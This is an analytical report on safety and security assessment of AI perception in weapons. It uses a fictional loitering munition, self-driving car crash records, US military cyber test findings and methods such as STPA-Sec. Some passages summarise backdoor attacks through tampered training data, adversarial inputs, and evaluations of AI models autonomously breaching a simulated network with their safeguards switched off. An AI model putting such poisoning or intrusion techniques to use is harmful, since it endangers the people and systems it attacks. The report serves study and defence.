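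The method suits a neural network better than code analysis does. Carter and colleagues quoted a warning from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that a neural network may have no meaningful internal structure to examine. Developers can still examine the data, but a complete data set does not guarantee a correct network. A network trained on thousands of buses may still mislabel some. The list also depends on what experts can imagine, and a general list of vision problems will not include every kind of farm machinery in a particular war zone. Carter and colleagues proposed the method to start discussion, reported no trial on a weapon, and did not speak for the Army.

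The proposal fits well with the Navy's work. Carter and colleagues listed two of Nagy's data measurements, the ranking and grouping of attributes, among the ways to verify a finished data set. Engineers could use data hazard analysis to find that buses need their own class, then use Nagy's error table to see how often the network misclassifies them.

### The Army's adapted risk assessment

*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, by Mutuel of the safety office at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, is the work closest to a real weapon. Mutuel objects that, when approving equipment for soldiers, the Army has treated risks in the design separately from risks in the way a unit uses it. For the munition, an engineer would assess the network and a commander would assess the mission area. Yet the chance of hitting a bus depends on both,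 since the same network is far more dangerous beside a motorway than in an empty desert. Mutuel wants a single assessment of the combined risk.

The safety office uses STPA for this and fits its four steps into the eight elements of MIL-STD-882E. The analysts count civilians, ground troops, maintainers and commanders as stakeholders. They tried the method on the Army's plans for future helicopters and "launched effects", uncrewed systems that an aircraft releases in flight. According to Mutuel, it revealed missing interfaces between systems and produced test cases for several engineering disciplines at once. The slides do not include the number of missing interfaces or what the Army did about them.

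The trial examined a real acquisition effort, but not a finished weapon. Its scenarios involved the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, which the Army cancelled in February 2024. The reported findings concern connections between systems, where STPA is already strong, rather than errors inside a neural network. Mutuel calls system-theoretic analysis an avenue, not a complete solution.

The command expects to assess AI that makes and acts on its own decisions, as long as a person can override it. That could include weapons that count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09. The command has therefore begun revising its software safety regulation, including the criteria for control category and how engineers set the level of rigor. Mutuel also expects the units that receive such systems to monitor them and report problems, because the analysis before fielding will not find them all.

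Other proposals give users an even larger role. Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, a Navy briefing co-written by Nagy, expect commanders to decide whether to use learned models. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming with Robotic Wingmen*, recommend a tool that would use rankings of data criteria to quickly tell commanders how much risk they are taking with uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones. Such a tool would help the trusting user in the Navy's table of concerns, but a good overall rating could hide a missing class, just as 99% accuracy hid the buses.

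## Self-driving car crashes as evidence about machine perception in weapons

Records of a network's mistakes in real use would reveal some of the errors that nobody thought to test for, but militaries rarely publish them. A list of objects that a munition misidentifies would help an enemy. A loitering munition also destroys its camera and memory when it attacks, so investigators may never learn how its network scored the object it hit.

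Cummings therefore looked at self-driving cars, which also use neural networks to recognise objects but operate in public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that happen while a vehicle's automation is engaged. Cummings and a colleague used these reports to sort San Francisco crashes from 2023 by what had gone wrong.

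### Four kinds of crash

The table gives the share of crashes in each category, with an equivalent for the fictional loitering munition.

| Category | Share | Example on the road | Equivalent for the munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | Car brakes hard for an obstacle that is not there, and the driver behind hits it | Network labels a shadow "armoured vehicle" |
| Unexpected action by others | 33% | Truck backs into the car's path | Bus driver pulls in behind a tank to take cover |
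| Missed detection | 10% | Car hits a pole or a gate | Network finds the tank but not the people beside it |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Car detects a cyclist but leaves too little room | Software labels everything correctly but starts a dive as a bus draws level with the tank |

According to Cummings, designers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, which together caused 17% of the crashes. The other categories emerged once the cars were on real roads. If this is right, a hazard list written before deployment would have omitted the causes of most crashes.

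The claim needs some qualification, because Cummings also writes that researchers have long known these cars can detect obstacles that do not exist. Designers may instead have missed the consequence. Braking for nothing is harmless on an empty road but can cause a crash if another car is following closely. An analyst using STPA would look for this by asking in which contexts "brake" is an unsafe command.

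A car's software reacts to a phantom obstacle by slowing down, but a munition has no equally mild response and dives at a phantom tank. Labels also matter more in a weapon, because the decision to attack depends entirely on them. A car should avoid hitting almost any solid object, so it can often drive safely without knowing whether the object is a bin or a child. A bus mislabelled as a tank doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories, because the network has detected a real object but put it in the wrong class.

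The shares themselves do not apply to weapons. They depend on how people drive in San Francisco, and the first category contains only "possible" false detections, which Cummings inferred from crashes in which cars braked hard and were hit from behind.

### The Cruise accident, step by step

Cummings's main example of an unexpected action by others is an accident on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the sequence in a partly redacted analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the analysis's timelines into one. The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the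 pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Output of the car's software | Action of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | Pedestrian is crossing ahead, against the signal | She will be out of the lane in time | Keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Pedestrian is in the next lane, with the Nissan approaching | Her path and the Nissan's may meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them | Keeps accelerating |
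| −2.9 | Nissan hits her | Neither will enter the car's lane | Holds its speed at about 18 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Tracks her only intermittently | Speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 | She is still in the lane | Something occupies the road ahead | Starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | Car hits her at 18.6 mph | Side impact | Brakes to a stop |
| 1.83 | She is under the car | The car is not yet in the outermost lane | Moves forward to pull over |
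| 5.8 | Her body is resisting the car's motion | The wheels are not turning together | Begins to stop, and comes to rest at 8.8 seconds |

The car's collision checker predicted an impact 0.41 seconds beforehand. About seven seconds earlier, the software had predicted only that the pedestrian would cross the car's lane. The timeline therefore does not support Cummings's claim that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds in advance.

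Whether the car could have avoided hitting her depends partly on what it is compared with. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, but that a reasonable human driver would probably not have reacted in time. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that the car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she spent crossing its lane. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to respond.

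The dragging is easier to explain. The car's body blocked most of the area just in front of the bumper from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The lidar could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software looked for a place to stop further on.

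Exponent concluded that the unstable label did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the car treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. The software had the right response for a person in front of the car, but it had the person's location wrong. The munition whose navigation unit ran a second behind its camera would make the same kind of error.

### Where an analysis could have caught it

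Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so an FMEA of the car's parts would have had no component failure to start from. A monitor for mechanical problems helped by accident when it detected the uneven wheel rotation and stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

STPA could have caught the second movement with one short entry: *the car pulls over while a person is underneath it*. The resulting requirement might be that the car stays still after hitting anything other than a vehicle until a person has checked. Cruise had remote staff who could do this, and they connected to the car's video within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. Waiting would have had a drawback, since Cruise's cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets and emergency crews. An analysis would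 at least have forced someone to weigh that drawback against the risk to a trapped pedestrian. Cruise later recalled the software because, as NHTSA summarised it, the car might pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary.

The earlier steps were harder to foresee. The planner compared each road user's predicted path only with the car's own, so an analyst could find the gap only by asking what would happen if two other road users hit each other. After the accident, Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override a methodical analysis. That is good advice. No method would have predicted this exact chain of events, but a more general question, such as what the car should do when it loses track of a person a few feet away, would have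 been enough.

### A hazard analysis for perception

*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) offers a way to generate such questions. Molloy and McDermid, of the University of York, adapted HAZOP, the chemical industry's guide-word method that also gave CV-HAZOP its name. Chemical engineers apply words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to the flow in a pipe, while the adapted method applies guide words to the information that a particular vehicle's perception software passes to its decision software.

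Molloy and McDermid divide the vehicle's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The decision software has to treat the vehicle's model of its surroundings as true because it has nothing to check the model against. If the model differs significantly from reality, the vehicle is in what they call a hazardous internal system state, and a correct decision rule can then produce a dangerous action.

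Analysts first describe a scenario, including the type of road, the goal, the weather limits and the people involved. They take one piece of information at a time, apply each guide word, and record the deviation, hazard, consequences, possible causes and any new safety requirement. The guide words fit errors that have already happened. "Other than" fits the case of a Tesla that classified the moon as an amber traffic light, and "more" fits that of a system for guiding aircraft on the ground that detected joins in the concrete as well as the painted centre lines.

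A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the usual list. An Uber test car's software repeatedly changed its label for Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not work out where she was going. It identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Applied to the munition, some rows might look like this:

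| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As well as | Network reports a vehicle where there is only a shadow | Dive at an empty field, or at anyone in it | Confirm a solid object with a second kind of sensor |
| Part of | Network finds the tank but not two people beside it | Bystanders die | Search the blast area for people before each dive |
| Other than | Network labels a bus "armoured vehicle" | Dive on the bus | Bar missions near roads until tests cover buses |
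| Late | Network recognises the bus only after the dive has begun | Munition cannot pull out in time | Set a last point for recognition, with time left to pull out |
| Intermittent | Label switches between "bus" and "armoured vehicle" | One wrong image starts a dive | Require agreement across several images, and keep the object's history |

The last row shows a weakness in the half-second rule derived earlier with STPA, which required the software to delete an object's label after losing sight of it. Deleting the label "armoured vehicle" is cautious because it withdraws permission to attack, but deleting "person" could be deadly, as the Cruise and Uber crashes suggest. The rule should therefore require the software to delete target labels quickly and keep bystander labels for longer.

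The main advantage over FMEA is that each row starts with incorrect information, whatever the cause, including a network behaving as it was trained to. For the Cruise car, applying the guide word "other than" to the location of an impact would have produced "front impact reported as side impact". Analysts filling in the consequence column would then have identified the pull-over.

The method is weaker on causes. The published tables for lane centring list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause in almost every row. This is true, but it gives an engineer little to fix, and the tables give no rate for it. Molloy and McDermid also analysed one type of sensor at a time and left errors that affect several sensors together for later work, warning that the number of combinations could grow very rapidly. Their first trial was on a small delivery robot in a university building, so there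 is still little evidence that the method finds hazards other analysts would miss.

### Distribution shift

An analyst who has found a hazard still needs to know how often the network will make the error that causes it. Test results can mislead because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it receives in use. Molloy and McDermid note that learned models often fail outside their training data and tend to be overconfident about inputs that were rare in it. A network may give a tractor under a tarpaulin a score of 93% for "armoured vehicle", but this does not mean that 93 out of 100 objects with that score are armoured vehicles.

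Uncertainty in machine perception can come from three sources. The first is imperfect model fit, which causes some errors even on familiar kinds of images. The second is poor data quality, for instance when rain covers the munition's lens. The third is use outside the intended scope, such as sending a munition trained on images of European farmland to a city in the Gulf. Testing on images held back from the original collection mainly measures the first source.

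Even a small change in the type of images can reduce a network's accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing networks fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Those networks are now old and the pictures were ordinary photographs, so the figures do not predict the error rate of a current aerial detector. But accuracy fell without any camouflage, smoke or unfamiliar terrain, which a weapon might encounter in its first week of use.

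### How many trials would be enough

Suppose an army tests the munition *n* times and it never dives at the wrong object. If the true probability of a wrong dive is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the probability is below some value, the army needs enough trials that a munition with that value would have produced a clean record at most 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives:

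p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies this to the example probability scale in MIL-STD-882E, for a mishap that could kill someone.

| Trials with no wrong dive | Probability is below | Level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Occasional | High |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Remote | Serious |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Improbable | Medium |

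At 100 trials a day, the last row would take 82 years. A single wrong dive would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. The army also could not reach the number by counting each video frame as a trial. Thirty images of the same bus taken within one second amount to roughly one trial, because whatever causes an error on the first image will probably cause the same error on the others.

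The trials must represent real missions too. Suppose the army somehow completes three million perfect trials, all in summer. In service, 1% of missions take place in snow, where the munition makes a wrong dive once in every ten missions:

P(wrong dive) = 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

The army should then expect ten wrong dives in 10,000 missions, although its test record supported a figure of less than 0.01. A few dozen trials in snow would probably have revealed the problem, which no number of summer trials could have done.

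Simulation can supply many trials cheaply, but it covers only the conditions that programmers put into it. Cummings argues that developers who rely on it alone may never discover some failures, and wants governments to build physical test ranges. Strictly speaking, the number of trials applies only to the set of weights tested, so engineers who retrain the network need a separate argument for why the old trials still apply.

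### Newer data from driverless cars

Driverless cars have accumulated the kind of record the calculation requires. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites figures from Waymo, the largest US operator, of 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 200 million miles is ten million hours. An army that flew all 10,000 of its munitions for half an hour each would use up its stock and collect 5,000 hours.

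Self-driving cars also have a much better safety record than Cummings's categories might suggest. An insurance comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with newer cars with driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues in which driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. For automated vehicles as a whole, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, though the mileage is partly extrapolated.

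Cummings reported shares of crashes, and a share can rise while the danger falls. She is concerned that other vehicles hit self-driving cars from behind in 50% of their crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and a driverless fleet has 68% fewer:

Human drivers hit from behind = 100 × 30% = 30

Driverless cars hit from behind = 32 × 50% = 16

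The driverless cars would be hit from behind about half as often despite the higher share. The figures come from different studies, so the comparison is only illustrative.

It is also uncertain how many of these crashes involved phantom obstacles. Jang used a language model to sort crash reports by type and compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the automated car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit another vehicle. This could mean that automated cars are good at avoiding the vehicle ahead, that they brake in ways other drivers do not expect, or both. Jang found no sign of bias from abrupt braking, because automated cars were not unusually likely to be stationary at impact. That check is weak, since a car braking hard for a phantom obstacle may still be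 moving when the driver behind hits it.

NHTSA (2024) examined the braking more directly. It reviewed 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise cars, without judging whether each was appropriate, and linked ten crashes to the cars' behaviour, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Cruise's recall notice listed three possible causes: a wrong prediction about a vehicle following closely, poorer sensor precision at short range, and a mistaken response to a risk ahead. Only the last resembles a phantom obstacle. But all three are errors of machine perception or prediction, so the investigation supports Cummings's general concern better than her name for the category.

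Her strongest objection to the safety record is that the cars have human help. She writes that every operator relies on remote staff who interpret scenes for the cars or take control of them, so claims that AI drives better than humans are false. The crash rates do describe the combined performance of cars, maps, remote staff and maintenance crews. That combination can still be safer than a human driver, which is what a passenger cares about. The objection is stronger for a weapon, because the munition may have no radio link and its dive may be over before anyone can help.

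### The risk chart and generative AI

Cummings puts generative AI in weapons at the extreme of a simple chart that plots non-determinism against danger to people. Robot vacuum cleaners are near the bottom, since little happens if they choose an odd route. Mental health chatbots are around the middle, and self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft are just below the weapons.

The chart resembles the risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E, with non-determinism in place of probability. Non-determinism is not the same as probability, since a deterministic network can mislabel the same image of a bus every time. The chart is useful for deciding which systems need close examination, but an official could not accept or reject a particular weapon based on its position on the chart.

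Her evidence on generative AI is dated. It comes from studies published between 2020 and 2024, several of them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and includes a best score of 53% on spatial reasoning tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, especially in mathematics, which she says they cannot do reliably, so the old scores are no longer a good reason to rule out a current model. Her question about how anyone would verify such a model for a weapon is still open, because a high average score does not give the probability of a rare and lethal error.

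### City streets and battlefields

Driverless cars work in cities that their operators have mapped in detail, on roads with painted lanes and speed limits. Most people around them are trying to avoid a collision. In a war, shelling can change the landscape overnight, soldiers hide their vehicles, and an opponent may try to deceive the sensors. Civilians also behave in ways that a peacetime data set will not contain, such as driving off-road at night without lights or sheltering beside military vehicles.

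A car that cannot interpret its surroundings can usually stop, though the Cruise accident shows that developers must also plan how it stops. Its operator can then recover the recordings, correct the software and update the whole fleet. After a munition explodes, its makers may have only a few seconds of transmitted video, or nothing, and the wreckage may be in enemy territory. Even car companies learn slowly from accidents. Cummings criticises them for refusing to share their reports with each other, whereas airlines shared theirs in the 1990s.

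A munition has some advantages over a car. A car in traffic has to deal with every object it meets, while a munition can ignore anything it does not recognise with high confidence and end its flight without attacking. A commander can also send it to an area with few civilians, such as open sea. But a stricter confidence threshold makes the munition miss more real tanks, including some that are firing on friendly troops, so a unit under fire will have good reason to ask for a looser one.

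## Cybersecurity tests of US weapons and hazards caused by attack

An adversary causes a cyber-induced hazard by deliberately interfering with software, data or communications, whereas the errors of driverless cars were accidental. Public evidence on how easily an adversary could do this to a US weapon comes mainly from military test teams, who attack new weapons before they enter service, and from auditors who read the teams' reports.

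### The 2018 review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published its first report on the security of weapon programmes, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, in October 2018. Auditors read selected test reports from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine major programmes. Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had weaknesses that an opponent could use to compromise its mission.

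The test teams needed only fairly simple tools to get into the weapon systems. One two-person team gained access to a system in an hour and full control in a day. Another worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses listed in an earlier assessment.

Operators often could not tell an attack from an ordinary fault. When testers made one system restart, its operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's intrusion warning was always red, so its operators had stopped reacting to it. The crew of the Gettysburg reset their IFF equipment many times a day, so they would have had the same difficulty if an opponent had caused some of the faults.

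The nine programmes were not a representative sample. Their weapons were still in development, so the programmes had a chance to fix them before fielding. But the testers worked under limits that a real opponent would not face. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, one team had only 41 hours, and the teams generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic because the testers had received design information. Test organisations replied that this information partly makes up for having far less time and money than a hostile state.

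GAO warned that a cyberattack on a weapon could lead to deaths, but it did not report whether any test team could have made a weapon fire at the wrong target. The closest case it reported was a test that had to stop over safety concerns after the team ran a basic scan of the system.

### Reports since 2018

GAO's 2021 follow-up found that the Pentagon had improved its guidance and testing, but some contracts contained no cybersecurity requirements when the military signed them. Others did not explain how the government would check the contractor's work.

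DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, doubted that its own tests were hard enough. Its *Cyber Assessments*, which covers 2019, warned of a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams, who play the attacker, and hostile states. Two years later, *Cyber Assessment Program* described 45 assessments of networks, systems and missions during military exercises. In its 2022 report, DOT&E still blamed shortages of staff and resources for its limited ability to imitate a state attacker. The 2023 report is more relevant to a munition whose only outside connection is by radio, because it found that relatively simple attacks through radio signals had critically disrupted missions.

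The latest edition, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), rated six of 12 systems as survivable. Four were not survivable and two were partly survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) were rated survivable. The improvement may be real, but 12 systems are too few to establish it. If the true share were still 30%, a batch of 12 would include at least six survivable systems about 12% of the time. Survivability also covers physical attack, so the share doesn't measure cybersecurity alone.

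DOT&E also listed networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testing, and it had no data yet on the cyber survivability of two new versions of the Tomahawk missile.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported GAO's finding that staff cuts since May 2025 limit the depth and breadth of oversight by DOT&E, the testing office. The remaining staff cover more programmes, often outside their own fields, and lack expertise in electronic warfare, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. GAO concluded that this makes weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

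### Why probabilities fail against an opponent

A risk matrix requires a probability for each mishap. Assigning one is reasonable for a welded contact, because contacts weld at much the same rate whatever is beneath the munition. It is harder to justify for an attack, because an opponent can choose when to attack based on what is beneath the munition.

Suppose a fault takes the loitering munition outside its mission area once in 1,000 missions, and there is a bus nearby on one mission in 100. If the two are independent:

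P(fault with a bus nearby) = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Now suppose an opponent can cause the same fault on one mission in 1,000 and wants the army to be blamed for killing civilians. If the opponent waits for a mission with a bus nearby, the risk of killing civilians rises a hundredfold to 1 in 1,000, even though the fault is no more frequent.

Opponents can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts will probably produce at least one success:

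P(at least one success) = 1 − (99/100)³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Once a method works on one munition, it will probably work on every other munition with the same software, so later attempts are no longer independent. A failed attempt may also teach the opponent something useful for the next one, whereas one welded contact does not make another more likely.

Finally, an opponent looks for the weakest safeguard, so strengthening a strong one while leaving a weak one alone does not make the opponent's task harder. Several minor weaknesses may also combine into a serious one, which GAO calls vulnerability chaining. An analyst who rates each weakness separately could rate them all low or moderate and miss the combination.

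An analyst can still get a useful number by assuming that an opponent will attack and estimating how often the attack would succeed. A red team can partly measure this, but the result depends on the team's skill, and it is not the probability per mission that the matrix requires.

### One intrusion, two safeguards

In the first fault tree for the munition, an unwanted release required the arming switch and the flight computer to fail together, with a probability of one in a million. Suppose a single intrusion can defeat both safeguards and occurs on one mission in 1,000, an illustrative figure that no public data support.

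```
Unwanted release outside the mission area        about 1,001 in 1,000,000
  |
  OR (either is enough)
  |-- One intrusion defeats both safeguards      1,000 in 1,000,000
  |-- AND (both must happen)                     1 in 1,000,000
        |-- Arming switch closes too early       1 in 1,000
        |-- Flight computer fails to block dive  1 in 1,000
```

P(release) ≈ 1/1,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 1,001/1,000,000

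The risk is about a thousand times higher. If the army flies 10,000 munitions, it should expect about ten unwanted releases instead of 0.01. On the example scale in MIL-STD-882E, the probability moves from Remote to Occasional, and the risk from Serious to High.

More reliable parts would hardly help. An arming switch that failed a tenth as often would lower the total only from 1,001 to about 1,000.1 in a million. For the intrusion to matter less than the accidental failures, it would have to occur on fewer than one mission in a million, and no practical test could demonstrate that. The useful fix is to separate the safeguards so that no single intrusion can reach both. For example, a mechanical timer with no connection to the flight computer could keep the warhead unarmed for the first part of the flight.

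### Six routes from attack to hazard

Traditional hazard analysis assumes that no one is attacking. Each of the six routes in the table violates that assumption and one other.

| Route | Possible result for the munition | Other assumption defeated |
|---|---|---|
| False position or identification data | Both safeguards treat a place outside the mission area as inside it | Failures are independent |
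| Altered commands | Munition obeys a valid-looking order to search the wrong area | Mishaps come from failures |
| Lost links | Soldier's "abort" does not arrive | Failures are independent |
| Corrupted updates | Every munition receives the same harmful change | The configuration is fixed |
| Tampered training data | Network passes its tests but mislabels certain objects | Software is deterministic, so tests are a good guide to other inputs |
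| Inputs made to fool a classifier | Network labels a harmless object "armoured vehicle" | The environment is known |

Engineers plan for radio failures, but they may treat them as independent of the need to abort. They might calculate that the link fails on one mission in 100 and that a soldier needs to abort one mission in 100, so both happen together on one mission in 10,000. An opponent who jams radios during a battle makes the two more likely to coincide, because people and vehicles are also most likely to move into the munition's path during a battle.

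By corrupting a software update, an attacker could make thousands of weapons unsafe with a single intrusion, which might occur at a contractor's office long before a mission. DOT&E therefore recommends cyber assessments of the supply chains and "software factories" that produce military code.

Tampering with training data is harder to find than a changed line of code. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University showed that a network trained on tampered images could perform well on ordinary ones, and so pass an ordinary accuracy test, but still misread a stop sign that carried a particular sticker. One of the Navy's proposed tasks for learned functions is to reserve a random portion of the data for testing. This does not help if the data has already been tampered with, because the test set will contain some of the same wrong labels and the engineers will mark the network's wrong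 answers as correct. They need a second set of images from a source the opponent could not reach.

Unlike the accidental perception errors of driverless cars, errors caused by an attack come from inputs that someone has searched for. Three thousand trials without a wrong dive are evidence about the objects in those trials, but only weak evidence about an object that an opponent designed to cause an error. Adding a second network may not help much either. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that altered images that fooled one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different data. They altered digital image files directly, though, and deceiving a moving camera from the ground in changing light is harder.

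An opponent will usually want to hide its tanks, which threatens the mission more than it threatens civilians. But hiding them can create a hazard indirectly. If tanks start to look like lorries, the army may retrain the network or lower its confidence threshold, and the munition will then be more likely to attack real lorries.

### Separate offices and different losses

The people who work on safety and on security under the Pentagon's separate rules also mean different things by a loss.

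| Work | Loss to prevent | Example for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Death, injury, or damage to property or the environment | It dives on a bus |
| Cybersecurity | Loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information | Someone reads or changes its mission area |
| Cyber resilience | Failure of the mission after an attack | It cannot strike after losing its radio link |

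A security analyst might give the mission area's coordinates a low secrecy rating because nobody needs them after a half-hour flight. A good analyst would also consider what happens if someone changes them, but would need the safety engineer's work to know that a change could kill people. The safety engineer may assume the coordinates are correct because protecting them is the security office's job. As with the Tornado and Patriot, each could close the item because they expect the other to deal with the hazard.

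Resilience can conflict with safety. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, the department's guidebook for cyber testing during development aims at "ensuring the mission continues even if the system is compromised". That aim is sensible for a radar defending a city, but a munition with a corrupted target finder may be safest if it gives up the mission. If the munition continued and successfully attacked a tank, a tester could record this as evidence of resilience, while a safety engineer would ask why it was still armed.

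Security patches can also bring safety and security into conflict. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that full testing could take months. Installing a patch before testing is finished might create a new hazard, but waiting leaves a known weakness open. Neither the safety office nor the security office can settle this alone, because the decision requires comparing both risks.

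The separation is not complete, since DTE&A, the Pentagon office that oversees testing during development, expects systems to recover from the loss of safety-critical functions. It wants test results to inform decisions including acquisition and security authorisation, but does not mention the safety engineers' hazard record. Unless someone copies the results into that record, an official could accept a risk based on the old fault tree even after a red team had defeated both safeguards.

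### STPA-Sec and other combined methods

William Young, a US Air Force officer, and Nancy Leveson introduced STPA-Sec in 2013 to analyse safety and security together. Analysts begin as they do in STPA, but look for deliberate as well as accidental causes of unsafe commands.

Take the unsafe action "flight computer arms the warhead outside the mission area". A faulty receiver could cause it, and so could false position data from an opponent. One requirement can cover both:

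*The flight computer must compare the satellite position with an estimate from the munition's motion sensors, and must not arm the warhead if the two differ by more than 200 metres.*

If the motion sensors can themselves be wrong by 100 metres, a false position up to 300 metres from the truth could still pass the check:

200 + 100 = 300 metres

The soldier would therefore have to draw the mission area at least 300 metres from anything the munition must not attack. The analyst also has to consider that an opponent could now stop the munition from attacking by creating a discrepancy between the two positions. That might leave friendly troops exposed, but it is probably better than having an armed munition in the wrong place.

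The analyst reached this requirement without knowing who the opponent was or how the attack worked, which Young and Leveson consider the method's main advantage. The losses that matter to an army change little, even as lists of known threats go out of date.

The evidence so far consists mostly of demonstrations. Bryan Carter, Georgios Bakirtzis and colleagues applied a related method to a reconnaissance drone in 2018. In 2017, Ivo Friedberg and colleagues developed STPA-SafeSec, which links the control diagram to the physical equipment, and tried it on part of a power grid. Christoph Schmittner and colleagues used STPA-Sec on the battery system of a hybrid car in 2016 and found several limitations in its security guidance. These studies show that analysts can use the methods to derive requirements. They do not compare the number of successful attacks on systems designed with and without STPA-Sec,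 which would be much stronger evidence.

The main objection to STPA-Sec is that it does not rank threats, so it shares STPA's difficulty in choosing which scenarios to address first. Other methods do rank threats. FMVEA, also by Schmittner and colleagues, adds deliberate threats to the rows of an FMEA and rates their likelihood. Attack trees, which Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, look like fault trees but can use the attacker's costs instead of probabilities. The analyst adds up the costs of steps that must all be completed, and takes the cheapest route when any one of several is enough.

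With invented costs for the munition:

Defeat the two safeguards separately = $400,000 + $300,000 = $700,000

Corrupt the position data that both use = $20,000

Cheapest route = $20,000

This ranking points to the shared data immediately and doesn't require guessing how often an opponent will attack. An analyst could use STPA-Sec to find the scenarios and an attack tree to rank them. But the costs are estimates of what attackers can do and can go out of date quickly.

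### AI that can carry out attacks

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network, Zero Energy, had strong security controls, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first success by any model on a much easier test, a small and weakly defended network.

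Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Unlike company networks, many weapons use unusual hardware, and some have no internet connection, so an attacker may need to be nearby or have a specimen to study. But weapons often contain commercial and open-source software, and they depend on ordinary computers for design, maintenance and mission planning. An opponent could reach a munition's training data or updates through a contractor's network without touching the munition. The absence of defenders is also less reassuring for weapons than for a bank, because operators in the 2018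 review often failed to notice the testers.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class, so a very well-protected system may still be beyond them.

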